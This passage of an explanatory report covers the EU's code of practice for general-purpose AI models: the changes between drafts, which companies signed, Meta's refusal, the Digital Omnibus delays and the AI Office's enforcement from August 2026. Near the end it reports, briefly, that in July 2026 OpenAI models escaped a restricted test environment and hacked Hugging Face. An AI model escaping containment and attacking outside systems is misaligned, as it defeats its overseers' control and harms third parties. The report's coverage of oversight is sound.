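| Risks to fundamental rights | On a list "for potential consideration"; assessment only on certain conditions | One of five types of risk that every provider in this class must consider | Strengthened, but the company still decides which risks are systemic |
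| Criteria for accepting risks other than the four mandatory ones | Levels of danger optional | Levels of danger or other criteria required for every risk identified | Strengthened |
| Levels of danger for the four mandatory risks | At least one that the company treats as unacceptable | At least one that the model has not reached | Weakened |
| Outside evaluation before release | Required from November 2025, with exceptions | Required, with similar exceptions and no grace period | Kept, slightly strengthened |
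| Datasets acquired from others | "Reasonable efforts" to find out whether the supplier's crawlers followed robots.txt | No equivalent measure | Dropped |

The final text includes fundamental rights among the five types of risk from which a company must compile its initial list, and gives non-discrimination, privacy and democratic processes as examples. The company must explain in its report to the AI Office how it compiled that list.

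The published code keeps the test of high-impact capabilities, however, so a company can consider discrimination and conclude that it need not assess it further. The four mandatory risks are the same as in March, although the description of harmful manipulation now mentions possible damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights. This is a modest improvement on the third draft but still a retreat from the second, which made large-scale illegal discrimination a mandatory risk. The FT's reference to "previous draft versions" is therefore defensible on this point, although the latest changes had slightly strengthened the text.

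LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) noted in March that the third draft had narrowed the requirement for outside evaluation. Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally* reported at the time that technology lobby groups still found it "burdensome". The drafters kept it anyway, along with the exception for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator.

They also kept an exception for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The earlier model can be any that was on the market before the code came out, even if it never went through the code's risk assessment, as long as there is no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Other conditions narrow what could otherwise be a large loophole. The company must know the earlier model's inner workings well. The new model must also score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially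 raise the risk, so a lab releasing its most capable model yet would rarely qualify.

The safety chapter's clearest loss is in how companies set their limits. The third draft required companies to define an unacceptable level of danger. The final text instead requires them to define a level that the model has not yet reached and to explain how they use their levels to decide what is acceptable. Companies must still hold back a model whose risks they find unacceptable, but outsiders have a less fixed limit to hold them to.

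The Future Society complained that providers had won "unilateral discretion over the most fundamental aspects of risk management", according to Transformer's *What the EU code of practice actually requires*. The complaint is largely right about thresholds, though companies already set their own under the third draft. It is less accurate about identifying risks, since the code fixes four of them.

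Transformer also quoted Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a think tank, who objected that the AI Office would receive reports on models only after release. Reports are normally due at release, but the chapter still gives the office no time to review them before the public can use the model. He also called the rules on public disclosure "underwhelming". Companies have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, with sensitive material removed, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

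On the day the code was published, the safety chapter's drafters acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, but called the result the best framework of its kind in the world.

A group of members of the European Parliament criticised last-minute removals from the code and weaker provisions on assessing and reducing risk. But Benifei told Andrews that lawmakers had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. On 16 July he and McNamara, who led the Parliament's group monitoring the Act, endorsed the code as a "compromise that retains core protections", according to MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act’s code of practice* (2025).

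## Which companies signed, and what followed up to December 2026

On 11 July 2025, the day after the Commission published the code, OpenAI announced that it intended to sign. OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* made this conditional on the AI Board approving the text in its current form. The Commission and the board later confirmed that the code was adequate, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Music Business Worldwide's *Meta rejects EU’s AI Code of Practice* reported that Anthropic also said it would sign.

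Google said at the end of July that it would sign, less than six months after Kent Walker had called the plan a step in the wrong direction. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, the company said the final version came closer to supporting European innovation than the early drafts had. It still thought the Act and the code could slow AI development and use in Europe.

Euronews reported that the Commission named 26 first signatories on 1 August, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM. The Commission's list of 9 September 2026 is shorter.

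| Position on 9 September 2026 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, ServiceNow, WRITER, Cohere, Mistral AI, Black Forest Labs, Aleph Alpha, Pleias, LINAGORA, Almawave, Domyn, Fastweb, Dweve, Bria AI, AI Studio Delta, Open Hippo |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Not on the list | Meta; the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI |

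At least four of the original signatories are no longer listed. It is unconfirmed whether they withdrew or the Commission removed them. None of the large American signatories has left. Mistral and Black Forest Labs signed the code, although they had joined the chief executives' call for a two-year pause in the law.

xAI accepted the chapter with the heaviest duties and left out the other two. The Commission expects it to prove its compliance on transparency and copyright in another way. The Chinese developers are in the same position for all three chapters if they put models on the EU market.

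It is unconfirmed whether Moens or a colleague covered these decisions for the FT. The companies' statements and the Commission's list are firmer evidence of the decisions than news coverage.

### Meta's refusal and the complaint from Washington

Joel Kaplan announced on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025 that Meta would not sign the code. He wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). His reasons were that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and that some of its measures went far beyond the AI Act.

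Kaplan had made the second argument in February, about an earlier draft. It has some merit on outside evaluation, but that requirement is in the safety chapter, and a company can sign the chapters separately. Meta could have signed only the transparency chapter, just as xAI signed only the safety chapter. The argument about legal uncertainty is also questionable, because a company that doesn't sign has to persuade the AI Office that its own methods are good enough.

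The Commission says the Act still applies to companies that refuse to sign, as Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) also notes. The Commission also says these companies can expect more requests for information.

A commentator in Tech Policy Press' *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike* said that companies that signed would be on the "good guys list", while those that refused would make themselves targets. The same commentator said the Commission had offered model providers a grace period in private meetings and admitted it only after press reports. The Commission could not enforce these rules before August 2026 anyway, which limited the value of the offer.

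On 30 July 2025 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, objected that the EU was forcing leading US companies to sign the code to gain access to its large market. He attributed the signatures to last-minute tactics by the EU, whose AI Act he said was proving inadequate. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *Forcing AI companies to sign EU AI code is 'unfortunate'* that a former EU policymaker strongly rejected that assessment.

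Kratsios overstated the case, because access to the EU market depends on complying with the AI Act, and a company can do that without signing the code, as Meta chose to. But he had a point about the pressure to sign. The Commission wanted signatures, would supervise companies whether or not they signed, and had told them that signing would make supervision easier.

### The leaked plan and the Digital Omnibus

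In early November 2025 the FT reported that the Commission was considering changes to the AI Act itself. According to *EU considers weakening landmark AI Act amid pressure from Trump* (Nolan, 2025), the newspaper had seen a draft document and spoken to an unnamed senior EU official. The official said Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on possible adjustments to the Act and other digital laws.

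The official's remark is evidence of contact with Washington, but it doesn't prove that Washington caused the changes. The Commission had announced a simplification package in the summer and asked for evidence on it in September, and European companies and some member states had also asked for a delay.

The draft offered a one-year grace period to companies already using high-risk systems. It also postponed fines for breaches of the Act's transparency rules until August 2027. Thomas Regnier told Nolan that the Commission was still considering "various options" and had taken no formal decision.

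The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus later that month. The European Parliament and the member states adopted its changes to the AI Act in 2026, in a law the Commission calls the AI Omnibus. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists the final dates.

| Part of the AI Act | Draft seen by the FT | Law as adopted |
|---|---|---|
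| High-risk systems | One-year grace period for companies already using them | Rules start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
| Telling users about AI and marking AI-generated content | No fines until August 2027 | Rules started on 2 August 2026, with a short transition for some existing systems |
| Sexual content made without consent, and child sexual abuse material | No ban reported | Ban on systems that generate it from 2 December 2026 |
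| General-purpose models | No delay reported | No delay; enforcement started on 2 August 2026 |

The FT's story was right about the direction of the high-risk rules, though the final delay went further than the draft. Companies gained 16 months from the original August 2026 date, including those that had not yet put a system into use. Lawmakers were stricter than the draft on transparency. Providers of systems already on the market had only until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content, according to 高's (2026) report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

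These transparency rules are separate from the code's transparency chapter, which covers the technical documentation of a model. The rules cover what the public sees, such as a notice that a user is talking to a chatbot or a label on a deepfake. The Commission also has a second code of practice, on AI-generated content, which more than 180 organisations had signed by August 2026. Signing that code does not commit a company to the one for general-purpose models.

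The FT also published a long article, which the law firm Cooley noted in *How the EU Botched Its Attempt to Regulate AI* on 21 November 2025, two weeks after the story about the leak. Patrick Van Eecke, the Cooley partner whom the FT had quoted in July, told the paper that the Commission's "fundamental error" was to treat AI as a product rather than a process that keeps changing. The article is probably the FT feature on the Act as a case study for critics, which begins with the exhausting negotiations of December 2023. The byline is unconfirmed for both articles.

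Van Eecke's criticism fits the high-risk rules better than the code. The high-risk rules are based on EU product law, and the Commission postponed them. The code's safety chapter, by contrast, requires companies to keep monitoring a model after release.

### Enforcement from August 2026

During the year before enforcement began, the AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers about how they assessed and reduced systemic risk. It still treats these talks as its first choice, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If talking is not enough, it can now go further:

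1. It can formally request information. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to reply.
2. It can demand access to a model and evaluate it.
3. It can require the company to reduce a risk.
4. It can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

The Commission also gave the AI Office more outside help. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a secure channel for whistleblowers who work with providers. Businesses that build on a general-purpose model can report its provider through a separate channel.

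The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents general-purpose AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected providers to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". He had found the office very cooperative until then. If his wording reflects the office's view, the code has become the standard for all providers, including those that rejected it.

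Henna Virkkunen confirmed the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She said the Commission wanted to know how developers of the most advanced models stopped people, or an AI, from stealing them. It also asked how much access outside evaluators received and how companies monitored their models after release. The last two questions closely follow the code's safety chapter.

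More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. They had either failed to publish the required summary of their training data or ignored earlier informal questions. The list of signatories has only 22 names, so some of these companies must not have signed the code.

Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but she said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. It is therefore impossible to say whether the Commission has treated Meta more harshly than the signatories.

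### How the signatories say they comply

OpenAI has given the most direct account. Daws's *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (2026) reports that, shortly before enforcement began, the company explained how its work on safety, security and transparency matched the code. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reports that OpenAI also publishes summaries of its training data, and that Microsoft points to changes in its internal governance and risk management.

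Many of the other measures the companies advertise have little to do with the code. Anthropic announced a watermark that readers will not notice for text from future Claude models, and Google and Meta promised to adopt and develop similar tools. These measures respond to the rules on AI-generated content, so Meta could promise them without changing its mind about the code. The Act itself also requires training summaries like OpenAI's, whether or not a company signs the code.

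The signatories have also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the code consistently. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal study of the code's eighth commitment, which covers who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. Providers must divide that work into four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance. The study concentrates on this division because "the need for clarification is greatest here", and it offers companies a detailed checklist.

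More than a year after the code was published, the regulator was still working out what part of it required, which gives some support to Kaplan's complaint about legal uncertainty. But Meta faces the same uncertainty if the AI Office also uses the code to judge companies that didn't sign it.

### Complaints about the pace

The AI Office's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Two months later, the New York Times put the AI safety unit at about 40 people, as summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The two figures probably describe the same team. The team has to supervise some of the world's richest companies while competing with them for specialists.

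The shortage became more visible in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, according to 高. Euractiv reported that OpenAI did notify the EU under the AI Act, so his complaint may have been about timing.

The New York Times called the case murky for enforcement, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. Axel Voss, one of the lawmakers who had defended the Act against the third draft, said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

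Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned the office against concentrating its limited time on cyberattacks and loss of control at the expense of fundamental rights. She made the remark to Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*. Her concern continues the argument over the third draft. The Commission now lists threats to fundamental rights among the systemic risks that providers must address, but the code still lets companies decide whether their models pose such threats. If the office never asks about that decision, the wording on fundamental rights added in July 2025 will make little difference.

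Michael McNamara told Bertuzzi that the Trump administration might treat enforcement as an attack on American business, as it had when the Commission applied its rules on digital markets.

By late November 2026 the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. In a letter, campaign groups and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to follow up with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. They also objected that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked for the capacity to verify it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes both the questions and the letter. Uuk's employer, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns on AI safety, but the complaint about verification is sound, because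 a team of about 40 people cannot repeat many of the companies' tests.

The same newsletter credits Barbara Moens and Henry Foy with an FT article that month, the first on AI rules covered here with a confirmed Moens byline. They reported that the EU was renewing its push for a global agreement on AI, hoping that the US midterm elections had weakened Donald Trump. Ursula von der Leyen saw an opening in the new Congress but expected progress to take time. Virkkunen said Brussels was raising the issue in the G7, the G20 and the United Nations because incidents such as the Hugging Face hack often cross borders and were likely to happen again. The article is about international rules and, according to Uuk's summary, mentions enforcement only when discussing the Commission's questions to AI companies. No 2026 article by Moens on the code itself is confirmed.
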